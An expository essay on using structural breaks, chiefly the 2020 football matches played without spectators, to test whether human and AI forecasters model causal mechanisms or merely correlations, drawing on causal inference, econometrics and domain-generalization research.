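# Structural breaks as tests of whether forecasters model mechanisms or correlations

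## What a removed cause can show about a forecaster

Professional football returned to Germany on 16 May 2020, two months after the COVID-19 pandemic had halted it. Every Bundesliga team played without spectators, as the German broadcaster DW had reported beforehand. The top leagues of Spain, England and Italy resumed the following month, also without spectators. These matches raised the question of how much of the advantage of playing at home comes from the crowd, which forecasters had never needed to answer exactly.

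Home advantage is the extra goals, points or wins a team gets from playing at its own ground. Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (2020), in *Echoes*, examined 33,796 matches in Italian, French and European competitions since 2002 and found that the home team won 46% of them and the visitors 26%. The usual explanations, which van Ours (2026) reviews in *Psychological Pressure and Team Performance*, are crowd support, familiarity with the ground, and visitors' tiredness from travelling. In a normal season all three are present at every match. In May 2020 the crowds disappeared, but home teams still knew their grounds and visitors still had to travel.

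That made the restart a test of forecasters as well as of crowds. Here, a forecaster means any person, betting market, statistical model or trained AI system that makes predictions. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, so relations estimated before it may no longer hold. Two forecasters with equally good records may start to disagree after a break, and their errors may then show what each had learned.

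The ghost games were also a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researcher's control that changes a presumed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Governments closed the gates because of a virus, not because of match results, so a change in results after the closure is decent evidence about what crowds do.

### Correlation, mechanism and two sorts of break

Two quantities are correlated when they tend to move together. A mechanism is a causal relation that determines what happens to an outcome when something outside changes the cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the difference with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a bodily trait. Gene A influences the trait, while gene B correlates with it only because a common cause drives both. Someone who only measures gene activity can predict the trait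 equally well from either gene. But if a laboratory knocks out gene A, setting its activity to zero, the trait weakens, whereas knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged. The correlations alone are not enough to predict which knockout will weaken the trait.

Their formal definition also uses the idea of setting a value. X has a causal effect on Y if, for some pair of values, setting X to one rather than the other changes the distribution of Y. Causal theorists write the resulting distribution as p(Y | do(X = x)) to distinguish it from p(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x. These two distributions differ for gene B.

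Playing at home resembles a bundle of such genes. Every match in an ordinary season has a home crowd, a familiar pitch for one side and a journey for the other, so a forecaster can learn that home teams do better without learning which of these is responsible. A correlation-based forecaster relies on such patterns without representing what would change them. According to Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a purely statistical model is suited to prediction under constant conditions but not to predicting the effect of an intervention.

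A break can change either the causes or the relation between causes and effects. Another of their examples, which uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, shows the difference. The two countries will have different mixes of high and low stations, but temperature should depend on altitude in much the same way in both, because the physics is the same. Moving from Austria to Switzerland is therefore a break in the causes, since the altitudes change but the relation stays the same. If the air began to cool differently with height, that would be a break in the relation.

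In football, a break in the causes means that the crowd is gone, while a break in the relation means that the crowd is still there but matters less than it used to, perhaps because referees have become better at ignoring it. The relation may have changed slowly in England, where, as Reade and colleagues note, home advantage has declined substantially in recent decades although spectators kept coming. Easier travel for visiting teams would produce the same decline, however. A forecaster that has modelled the mechanism has what it needs to predict the effect of removing the crowd before any results are in. If the relation itself changes, a forecaster can be wrong even if it understood the old relation perfectly.

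The ghost games look like a clear break in the causes, but an attendance of zero lies far outside the range of ordinary seasons. The day before the restart, Singleton, Schreyer and Reade (2020) estimated in *Soccer returns in empty stadiums* that cutting a crowd from 25,000 to 6,000 would reduce the visitors' yellow cards by 0.05 per match, while closing the doors would reduce them by 0.5. A straight line through the ordinary variation would have given a reduction of about 0.07 for an empty ground, about a seventh of their estimate. A forecaster who identifies the right cause will still do badly if they are wrong about how its effect changes near the break.

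### Three forecasters with the same record

A small example shows why removing a cause can separate forecasters when ordinary accuracy scores cannot. In it, home advantage is worth an average of 0.26 goals a match. This is realistic, since *The Wisdom of No Crowds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2022) puts home advantage before the pandemic at 0.259 goals a match in the top German, Italian, English and Spanish leagues, after allowing for team strength. Three forecasters have learned the number, and each must now predict the average home margin between equal teams in an empty stadium.

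| Forecaster | Full stadium | Empty stadium | Share credited to the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.26 | none |
| B | 0.26 | 0.13 | half |
| C | 0.26 | 0 | all |

Each forecast has the form a + b × crowd, where crowd is 1 in a full stadium and 0 in an empty one. The part b depends on the spectators, and a comes from everything else about playing at home. As long as every stadium is full, the forecast is a + b, and the data determine only that sum. A splits it as 0.26 + 0, B as 0.13 + 0.13 and C as 0 + 0.26. Their forecasts are identical for every match, so no scoring rule can rank them, and another twenty seasons of full stadiums would not help. Once the crowd is gone, the forecast is a alone, so A predicts 0.26, B predicts 0.13 and C predicts 0.

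Suppose the average margin in empty stadiums comes out at 0.13, close to what Hegarty and Whelan measured. B's forecast is right, A's is 0.13 too high and C's is 0.13 too low. The two errors are the same size, but their signs show that A gave the crowd too little credit and C gave it too much. The result doesn't show why A kept its forecast at 0.26. A might be an expert who attributes the whole margin to travel and familiar turf, or a model with no variable for spectators.

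Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors, all about equally accurate on fresh data from the same source. Its simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β or D individually. With β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days, infections grow by about 10% a day, and with β = 0.6 per day and D = 2 days they grow at the same rate. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. The curves separate only when there are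 few enough people left to infect that the spread slows, and the early data come from before that point.

Both forecasters in that example use the correct equations, the same ones D'Amour and colleagues used to generate the data. But they lack a fact from outside the case counts, such as how long patients remain infectious, which epidemiologists get from clinical studies. Football had similar outside evidence, because authorities had occasionally shut spectators out before 2020, mostly to punish clubs for violence, racist abuse or corruption. Reade and colleagues found 160 such matches. The home team won 36% of them, against 46% with fans present, but the gap shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for team quality. Hegarty and Whelan report that study's estimate of the loss in goal difference as 0.11 goals with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence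 interval from a gain of about 0.2 goals to a loss of about 0.4. A, B and C all fall well within that interval, so a well-informed person could have defended any of the three in May 2020.

### Foresight, updating and human correction

People who say that a forecaster "adapted" to the pandemic can mean different things. The forecaster may have predicted the change before seeing any results, which is foresight. It may have revised its predictions quickly as results came in, which is updating. Or a person may have corrected its output.

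A forecaster shows foresight in the first forecast made after the break is known and before any outcome under the new conditions has been seen. Singleton and colleagues published one on 15 May 2020, a day before the first such outcome. They wrote that home advantage had been almost entirely wiped out in earlier matches behind closed doors, and that home teams could be expected to win less often. They also gave a mechanism, that referees punish visitors less when there is no crowd shouting at them, which puts them near forecaster C. But they based the size of the predicted effect on the raw gap between 46% and 36%, and that comparison weakened once the same researchers allowed for team quality.

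A forecaster can adjust to a change without modeling its cause. Suppose forecaster A recalculates home advantage every week as the average margin over the latest 100 matches. After 100 ghost games, its forecast will be near the new level, whatever that is, and its recent accuracy would suggest that it had understood the effect of empty stadiums. The return of the crowds would show that it had not. On the first day back, B's forecast goes straight to 0.26, while A still predicts ghost-game margins and needs another 100 matches to recover.

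Fast updating can even make forecasts worse. Hegarty and Whelan count only 11 home wins in the 54 Bundesliga matches of the first six rounds without spectators, less than half the usual share. A forecaster that took those results at face value would have favoured the away side when two equal teams met. The betting market, which had lowered its estimate of home advantage early on, barely reacted to those results, and later matches supported its estimate.

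Human correction is easy to overlook because the organisation as a whole performs well. The clothing retailer Stitch Fix uses an algorithm to recommend items to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. When customers began working from home, sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose by 350% in a quarter. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that the stylists had to anticipate the new tastes themselves because the software had no data on anything like them. Their work let the company adapt when its algorithm had not yet done so.

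Whether an adjustment counts as foresight or correction depends on what counts as the forecaster. In *The sound of silence* (Agapov, 2020), published on 26 May 2020, Dmitri Agapov, head of trading at the betting-data company Betgenius, explained how his firm was pricing matches without spectators. He reasoned that referees would no longer favour the home side and that home players would lose some motivation, and he advised bookmakers to expect home-win odds to lengthen by 4% to 5% on average. This reasoning counts as the forecaster's own if the firm is being tested, but if only its pricing software is being tested, it is a human correction and earns the software no credit. Germany had already been playing such matches for ten days, so the advice may partly reflect their results.

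Agapov's figures also show how little we learn from the direction of a forecast alone. Leaving the bookmaker's margin aside, odds that lengthen by 4% to 5% turn a 46% chance of a home win into about 44%. Singleton and colleagues, who also pointed to referees, had reported a historical drop to 36%. Both expected home teams to do worse, but Singleton and colleagues expected a change about five times as large.

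Of the three kinds of adapting, only foresight gives direct evidence about whether the forecaster had modeled the mechanism, because a first forecast has to come from information the forecaster already had. An updated forecast also contains information from the new results, and a corrected one contains information from the person who corrected it.

### Why this matters for AI systems

Developers usually test an AI system on examples held back from the collection that supplied its training data, which is like grading forecasters A, B and C on more full stadiums. Users then apply the system under different conditions. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, each using a different set of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The versions performed about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy varied far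 more on people from other backgrounds, and a version's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in the other group (a correlation of 0.135).

A cue can also be useful in the training data but absent later. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer image classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. Those marks are good evidence in a hospital archive, but a clinic would want to use the classifier on patients whom no doctor has examined yet, and their lesions would have no marks.

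## What passing or failing such a test can establish

People who treat a good first forecast as proof of understanding rely on a short argument:

1. A forecaster that has the right mechanism predicts correctly after an intervention on the cause.
2. This forecaster predicted correctly after the intervention.
3. So this forecaster has the right mechanism.

As a deduction this is invalid, because the first premise does not rule out correct predictions by forecasters who don't model the mechanism. The reverse argument, from a wrong forecast to a missing mechanism, is valid in form, but it relies on the first premise, which is false as worded. A forecaster can model all the right causes and still misjudge how strong one of them is or what else the event changed.

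### Two counterexamples

Take the same numbers as before, with home advantage worth 0.26 goals in a full stadium and 0.13 in an empty one.

Forecaster D is a program with no variable for spectators. Its designer worried that estimates become outdated when a league stops playing, so the program halves home advantage whenever a season stops midway for more than six weeks. No such stoppage appears in its records, so its forecasts for ordinary seasons are the same as everyone else's. In May 2020, after a two-month stoppage, D forecasts a home advantage of 0.13, which is exactly right, but it would have forecast the same figure if the stadiums had been full.

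Forecaster E has the correct causal graph, or map of what influences what. In this invented example, crowds affect results only through referees, while familiarity with the pitch and the visitors' travel affect results directly. E also knows that visitors receive half a yellow card less per match in an empty stadium. Suppose a card is really worth 0.26 goals, which makes the crowd worth 0.13. E believes a card is worth 0.6 goals, so it attributes 0.30 goals to the crowd. To match the home advantage of 0.26 goals it has always observed, E must attribute −0.04 to everything else, which becomes its first forecast for an empty stadium. That forecast misses by 0.17 goals, while Forecaster A, which ignores crowds, misses by 0.13.

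| | Ordinary season | Empty stadium | Full stadium after a long stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster D | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Forecaster E | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Actual margin | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

E needs one corrected coefficient to get every column right. D would need a new variable.

Pichler and Hartig (2023) found something like D's luck in a simulation for *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* They trained three kinds of algorithm to predict lung cancer from smoking and diet, with and without lung volume, which distorts the estimated effect of smoking. Models that used lung volume predicted better while conditions stayed the same, but worse in a simulated randomised trial, where lung volume no longer varied with the treatment. Among the models that used it, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) beat a neural network and boosted trees in the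 trial, although it was the worst of the three at separating the effects of correlated variables. Pichler and Hartig think this was probably chance, because one bias happened to help.

### When a pass is good evidence

A pass can still raise the probability that a forecaster models the mechanism, by an amount that depends on how often forecasters who don't model it would pass. Suppose a forecaster has a 25% chance of modeling the mechanism, and forecasters who model it pass 80% of the time. If forecasters who don't model it pass 40% of the time, a pass raises the probability from 25% to 40%. If they pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 73%. A failure lowers it to 10% in the first case and 7% in the second.

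Four in ten is a reasonable estimate of the chance of passing a lenient test by guessing. Someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 0.26 has a 38% chance of landing within 0.05 of 0.13. A test that only checks whether the forecast moved in the right direction is even easier to pass, since hardly anyone expected empty stadiums to help the home team.

Several lenient tests can add up to a strict one. Three passes, each twice as likely with the mechanism as without it, also raise a probability of 25% to 73%, provided that luck in one test does not carry over to the next. For D, a players' strike followed by full stadiums would meet that condition, but ghost games in a second league would not, because that league had also stopped for months.

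### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The economist Trygve Haavelmo described this problem in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), using the example of a driver who measures how a car's top speed depends on throttle position. On a flat, dry road, the relation may be very accurate, and it is enough for choosing a speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as some part of the engine changes. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. The rule that home teams gain 0.26 goals resembles the throttle relation. A referee's response to a shouting crowd is probably more autonomous, since it should hold regardless of the visitors' travel arrangements.

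In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the forecasting models of his day on the grounds that people act on what they expect a government to do, so an equation fitted under one policy can have that policy built into its coefficients. Suppose output rises by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expected. While inflation fluctuates around 2% and people expect 2%, a regression of output on inflation gives a slope of 0.5 and predicts accurately. The slope looks like a trade-off that a government could exploit. If the government raises average inflation to 6%, the regression predicts two extra points of output, but the gain is zero once people expect 6%.

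The size and length of an intervention affect what a test can establish. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) discuss a standard method for projecting the effects of interest rates, which treats each step on a new rate path as a surprise to the public. They consider it sensible for modest changes over short periods, but open to Lucas's objection when the changes are large or prolonged, because people would learn the new pattern. A long closure of stadiums might likewise be a different test from a short one. In the first games without spectators, visiting teams played as they had learned to play in front of hostile crowds, but over a whole season coaches could have changed that.

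### Super-exogeneity and its test

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave economists a way to state when Lucas's objection does not apply, in *Exogeneity* (1983). Let y be the outcome and z the presumed cause, here the goal margin and the attendance. Their joint distribution splits into two parts:

p(y, z) = p(y | z; λ₁) × p(z; λ₂)

The parameters λ₁ describe how the margin depends on attendance, and λ₂ describes how attendance behaves. Attendance is weakly exogenous if everything the researcher wants to know depends on λ₁ alone and the value of λ₂ places no restriction on λ₁. It is super-exogenous if, in addition, λ₁ stays the same when an intervention changes λ₂. Super-exogeneity is the condition that lets a forecaster use the old relation to predict margins in empty stadiums.

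Engle and Hendry published a test for super-exogeneity in 1993. The researcher first models z and finds where its average or variance shifted, then adds terms for those shifts to the equation for y. If z is super-exogenous, the added terms should have coefficients of zero, because the shifts should affect y only through z. In football, this means regressing the margin on attendance and adding an indicator for matches played behind closed doors.

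Such a test can reject a relation that has the right cause but the wrong shape. For yellow cards, a straight line fitted to ordinary attendances predicted a much smaller effect of closed doors than the one estimated. If the data were precise enough, the indicator for closed matches would pick up the difference and the test would reject the relation. But crowd size might still be the cause, with the step from a small crowd to no crowd mattering more than the step from a large crowd to a small one. With few closed matches, the test can also easily fail to reject a wrong relation, because the data may be too noisy for the indicator's coefficient to differ significantly from zero.

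### Invariant causal prediction

Engle and Hendry's test starts from a cause that the researcher has already chosen. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen reversed the procedure in 2016 and used stability to search for the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, such as different countries or the periods before and after a break. A set S of variables meets the invariance condition if, for every pair of environments e and f and every value x,

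pᵉ(Y | X_S = x) = pᶠ(Y | X_S = x)

For each possible set of variables S, the researcher tests the hypothesis that, once the variables in S are known, knowing the environment does not help predict the outcome Y. The researcher keeps the sets for which the data do not reject it and takes the variables those sets all share. With high probability, all of these variables are direct causes of Y. The guarantee requires that the environment does not act on Y directly, and the method may miss some causes.

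Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, give an example with two variables. One is a cause of a yes-or-no outcome, and the other is an effect of the outcome that also shifts with the environment. A model that uses both variables predicts more accurately than one that uses only the cause, so someone choosing by accuracy would pick it. But only the cause passes the invariance test, because the link between the outcome and its effect differs between the two environments.

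If there is only one environment, every set of variables passes, including the empty set, and the method returns nothing. Research on home crowds was close to this situation before 2020. Closing the stadiums created a second environment, so sets without attendance can now fail. But a set that includes attendance is hard to test properly because no attendance figure occurs in both environments. The researcher has to assume a curve between zero and ordinary crowd sizes, which is the same difficulty as with the yellow cards.

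### From low regret to a causal model

The theory so far concerns relations in data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a theorem about the agents that use those relations. It lets us infer mechanism from performance, as a test requires.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Forecasting fits this setting if the decision is the forecast and the utility falls as the error grows. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting attendance to zero. A mixture applies several such interventions with given probabilities.

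If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct from its decisions the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most δ, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may then drop out. The theorem has these conditions:

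- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt call such a task unmediated.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. This excludes easy tasks, such as naming the likelier winner when the league leader hosts the bottom club, where the answer is the same with or without a crowd.
- The regret bound holds for all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including variables that the agent cannot see.
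- The variables include all common causes, and the observer knows the utility function.

Even then, it holds only for "almost all" environments, because a variable in a few finely balanced environments can matter without ever changing the best decision. The agent may know which shift has occurred, just as every forecaster in May 2020 knew that the stadiums were empty.

In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan give a small example of how an observer can infer probabilities from an agent's decisions. The agent guesses whether a variable A will be 0 or 1 and earns one point if it is right. When another variable, B, is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, which the agent knows but the observer does not. The observer announces that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be forced to 1. Guessing 0 then earns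 0.7q points on average, and guessing 1 earns 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so a good agent switches its guess there, and the observer can calculate the probability as 1/(2q) = 0.7. The observer then repeats the test with B set to 1. The agent would guess 1 in that case, so the alternative is now to force A to 0. The agent switches at q = 5/9, so the probability that A is 1 is 1/(2q) = 0.9, and the probability that A is 0 is 0.1. Since the probability that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is set to 0 and 0.1 when B is set to 1, B must influence A.

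The observer needed many mixtures to find that switching point. If the observer had only set B to 0 and watched the agent guess 0, the probability could have been anything above one half. A numerical forecast reveals more than a guess, but a break still yields a forecast for only one intervention. Even with three yes-or-no causes, such as crowd, familiarity and travel, there are four local rules for each (leave it alone, switch it on, switch it off, reverse it). That makes 64 combinations, including the one that changes nothing. The theorem requires all of these and their mixtures, while closing the stadiums supplied only one. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts still has some causal knowledge, though less complete, but their theorem does not quantify how much evidence a single success provides.

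"Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model, so someone could extract the model from them. This does not establish whether the agent has a separate internal part that represents crowds or referees.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret. Forecaster E is not a counterexample, because the model's probabilities must be accurate as well as its graph.

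Many decisions change the world they are about, unlike a forecast of a football match. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to such mediated tasks. In an example from their earlier paper, an agent controls a sprinkler and is rewarded partly for wet grass, which the sprinkler produces. That paper's version of the result assumes that the observer already knows the causal links immediately around the decision. It also still requires optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions, whereas a single structural break tests only one shift.

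### What match results alone cannot settle

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if different values of it would produce different data. The share of home advantage that comes from the crowd is not identifiable from matches in full stadiums, as forecasters A, B and C showed. The 160 earlier matches behind closed doors made it identifiable, but the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.15 goals. It would take about 850 such matches to cut the standard error to 0.065 goals, so that an effect of 0.13 goals would be two standard errors from zero.

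Observational data may also fail to identify the direction of a cause. Kook and colleagues prove that two causal models can generate identical observations but differ in which variables cause the outcome. Richens and Everitt conclude that a forecaster that must cope with shifts in either of two variables, but has data only on their joint distribution, must first solve a causal discovery problem that is unsolvable without further assumptions.

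So a correct first forecast for the ghost games must have come from something other than ordinary results, such as experiments on referees, earlier matches played behind closed doors, general knowledge of how people behave under pressure, or luck. This makes a pass more informative in one way, since more data from ordinary matches could not have reliably produced it. But the test also measures access to outside evidence along with the ability to use it, so a forecaster that reasons well but lacks the research on referees might do worse than a weaker one that has it.

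Even the result of the intervention may not show which mechanism produced it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider a fair coin that someone alters so that it shows heads 75% of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. Observers who see only the long-run frequencies cannot tell which. Similarly, a fall of 0.13 goals in home advantage could have come from fairer referees or from less motivated home players. Two forecasters who disagree about the cause can issue the same forecast and both pass. Separating them requires forecasts of something closer to the mechanism, such as cards.

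### Does faster adaptation show a causal model?

The speed at which a model recovers after a break might be better evidence of whether it captures mechanisms than a single forecast, which establishes little. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that, among models that fit the old data equally well, the one with the correct causal structure adapts fastest to an intervention. The intuition is that an intervention changes only one mechanism, so a model organised by mechanisms has one part to relearn, while a model organised another way has several.

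In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) compared two models of a cause X and an effect Y, each of which can take K values. The causal model stores the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X. The anticausal model stores the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y. Both describe the original data perfectly. When something changes the distribution of X, the causal model has to relearn K numbers and the anticausal model K² + K, which came to 20 and 420 in their experiments, where K was 20. They proved that the squared distance between the old and new parameters is at least K times as large for the anticausal model, and in simulations the causal model adapted faster.

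The result changes when the intervention is on the effect, so that Y takes a new distribution that doesn't depend on X. The causal model then has to relearn the distribution of Y for every value of X, and its advantage can disappear. In one set of simulations, with reference distributions drawn evenly from all possible distributions, the anticausal model adapted consistently faster after these interventions, but the causal model was still faster when results were averaged over equal numbers of interventions on the cause and on the effect. With sparser reference distributions, neither model was consistently faster after interventions on the effect.

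Removing the crowd is an intervention on a cause, which is the case where the conjecture holds up. But the theorem compares two models that use the same learning method and start from the same fit. Real forecasters also differ in how heavily they weight recent matches, so adapting faster is weak evidence that a forecaster models mechanisms unless the forecasters are otherwise alike.

### Do causal predictors travel better?

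The theory suggests that a model should use only the causes of an outcome to predict it well under new conditions. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains several domains, such as different population groups, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on others.

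The researchers sorted the variables by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" group added variables such as obesity and diet, which may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. They put high blood pressure and high cholesterol in an anticausal group, because diabetes raises the risk of both. They then trained about 42,000 models.

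In all 16 tasks, the models that used every available variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domain and the new one. Using only causal variables did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new domain.

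Nastl and Hardt do not think that this contradicts the theory. The theory guarantees that a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large. Real datasets leave out some causes, and the shifts in them may be mild. Nastl and Hardt challenge the assumption that such guarantees apply to ordinary tables of data, and they place the burden of proof on people who recommend causal methods.

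Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's sorting of causal variables looks doubtful. In three of the datasets with the largest gaps, many variables labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many others were stable. Either the labels are wrong or unmeasured causes interfere. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the theory, but it also suggests that causal variables are hard to choose in practice, because Nastl and Hardt drew on published research and a medical practitioner and still may not have found the stable ones.

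Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which a model using only causal variables can predict better than one using all variables. The outcome is y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the cause, r stands for the non-causal variables and s is 1 in training. The full model predicts better when s stays at 1, but the causal model predicts better when s flips to −1. If x and r are independent, the full model's extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)², and the causal model's is proportional to s². The causal model therefore predicts better only when s is below one half, meaning that the non-causal relation has lost more than half its strength.

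The ghost games fall almost exactly on that threshold. Home advantage dropped by about half, so forecaster A, who kept all of it, and forecaster C, who removed all of it, missed by the same amount.

A second reply is about hidden common causes. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate an outcome that rises with X inside every environment. A regression on the pooled data nevertheless has a negative coefficient on X, because an unseen variable differs between environments and drives both X and the outcome. Adding a variable that carries information about the hidden one improves the predictions, even if the added variable causes nothing itself. That would explain why using all the variables worked so well for Nastl and Hardt. The same problem affects attendance. Rich clubs draw big crowds and also buy better players, so a regression of results on attendance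 will overstate the crowd's effect unless it includes some measure of team strength.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would make a model less accurate for relying on unstable correlations. They show that under such a shift, accuracy beforehand should not closely predict accuracy afterward, yet in most benchmarks it does. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this close relationship can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar examples, which can hide losses of accuracy.

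A classifier that uses direct causes may not perform best, even under a severe shift. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example with three classifiers. The first uses an unstable variable and is almost perfect in both training domains but wrong half the time in the new one. The second uses the direct causes and has a 20% error rate in every domain. The third uses only an effect of the outcome and is nearly perfect in every domain, because the process that produces that effect happens not to change. A test on these domains would therefore rank the third classifier first. This example does not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, but only because the theorem also requires success under shifts that disturb that process.

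Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) show in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that a small amount of new data may not be enough to choose between models. They study linear models trained on plentiful old data, each using a different set of possibly stable variables, with n labelled examples from the new conditions to choose between them. If the models' expected squared errors under the new conditions differ by much less than about 1/n, no procedure can reliably get the benefit of the better one. Large shifts tend to widen the difference, which is when causal knowledge helps. Between forecasters A and B, the difference is only 0.13², or about 0.017 per match. Single results often differ from the expected margin by a goal or two, so a few rounds of ghost games could not show which forecaster to trust.

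## Choosing a break that removes one cause and little else

More matches reduce the noise in a test, but they don't help if the event that emptied the stadiums also changed something else that affects home teams' results. A usable break has to meet six conditions.

1. The event removes the cause completely. If some spectators remain, the researcher has to know how the effect varies with crowd size, and the yellow-card estimates suggest that it doesn't follow a straight line.
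2. The reason for the removal has nothing to do with the outcome. If leagues closed the grounds of teams that were already playing badly, home results in closed matches would be poor even if crowds had no effect.
3. The other causes stay as they were. Otherwise the measured change is a sum of several effects, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the crowd.
4. Forecasters know about the removal before the first match. A forecaster that has not heard about the closed gates will predict a normal home advantage, however well it understands crowds.
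5. The event affects many outcomes. A few rounds of matches are too noisy to reveal an effect of 0.13 goals.
6. Some teams or leagues escape the change or feel it less. Anything else that happened at the same time should show up there too.

### Auditing the ghost games

The 2020 restart does well on most of these criteria. The closure applied to every club for a reason unrelated to results, and forecasters knew about it in advance. The last nine rounds of the Bundesliga had only 81 games without a crowd, but *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2022) counts 4,153 in the top leagues of 30 European countries between April 2020 and the start of October 2021. The change was also smaller in some leagues. Belarus kept playing in front of unrestricted crowds, and Denmark, Switzerland and Russia finished the season with limited ones.

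The third condition is the weak point. Reade and colleagues left the pandemic matches out of their main analysis because other things changed besides the absence of fans.

Eight days before the German restart, IFAB, which writes football's laws, let competitions raise the substitution limit from three to five per team, in *Five substitutes option temporarily allowed for competition organisers* (2020). Fresh players might help tired visitors more than their hosts, which would shrink home advantage and make the crowd look more important than it was. Dilger and Vischer (2023), in *Effects of the Rule Change from Three to Five Substitutions*, compared 836 Bundesliga matches under the old limit with 1,000 under the new one. Home teams went from 2.85 substitutions per match to 4.32, and visitors from 2.87 to 4.25, so home coaches used the rule slightly more. In the published version, they conclude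 that the rule nevertheless reduced the home bias. But stadiums were 90% full on average in the first group and 44% full in the second, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of smaller crowds. The raw home margin was 0.36 goals under the old limit and 0.37 under the new one.

England offers a cleaner comparison. The Premier League went back to three substitutions for the 2020–21 season (Burke, 2022, *How The Five-Sub Rule is Going to Transform Football*), while its grounds were still mostly empty. *Covid-19 and VAR decimate 'home advantage' in football leagues across Europe* (2020), by the consultancy LCP, reported that English results had barely changed in the summer of 2020 and that away wins rose significantly only in the new season. If the extra substitutions had caused the fall in home advantage, the fall should have come in the summer, when they were allowed.

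The crowded summer calendar could have lowered or raised home advantage. Krumer and Lechner (2018), in *Midweek Effect on Soccer Performance*, examined 2,013 Bundesliga matches and found that home advantage disappears in midweek. A league that adds midweek rounds might therefore lose home advantage even with full stadiums. But midweek matches also draw smaller crowds, which may explain part of the midweek effect. Reade and colleagues suggest that players short of training and rest may suffer more from travelling, which would raise home advantage and hide part of the loss from empty stadiums.

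The two-month layoff is the hardest other cause to rule out. *During and after COVID-19* (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, 2024) lists it among several changes that could have affected results, along with players avoiding physical contact and new procedures before matches. A home team that had lost its routines might gain less from its own ground, which would make the crowd's effect look larger than it was. This disruption should fade after some weeks of play, and home advantage in Germany was close to its old level the next season, although most matches still had no spectators. Schank and colleagues think that teams got used to empty stadiums, but they accept that a general lockdown effect could explain the same pattern. The lower divisions provide some evidence against a lockdown effect. Fischer and Haucap, whose work Schank and colleagues review, detected a fall in home wins only in the first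 division, although the second and third had much the same layoff. Clubs in the lower two divisions were used to emptier stadiums and had less of a crowd to lose.

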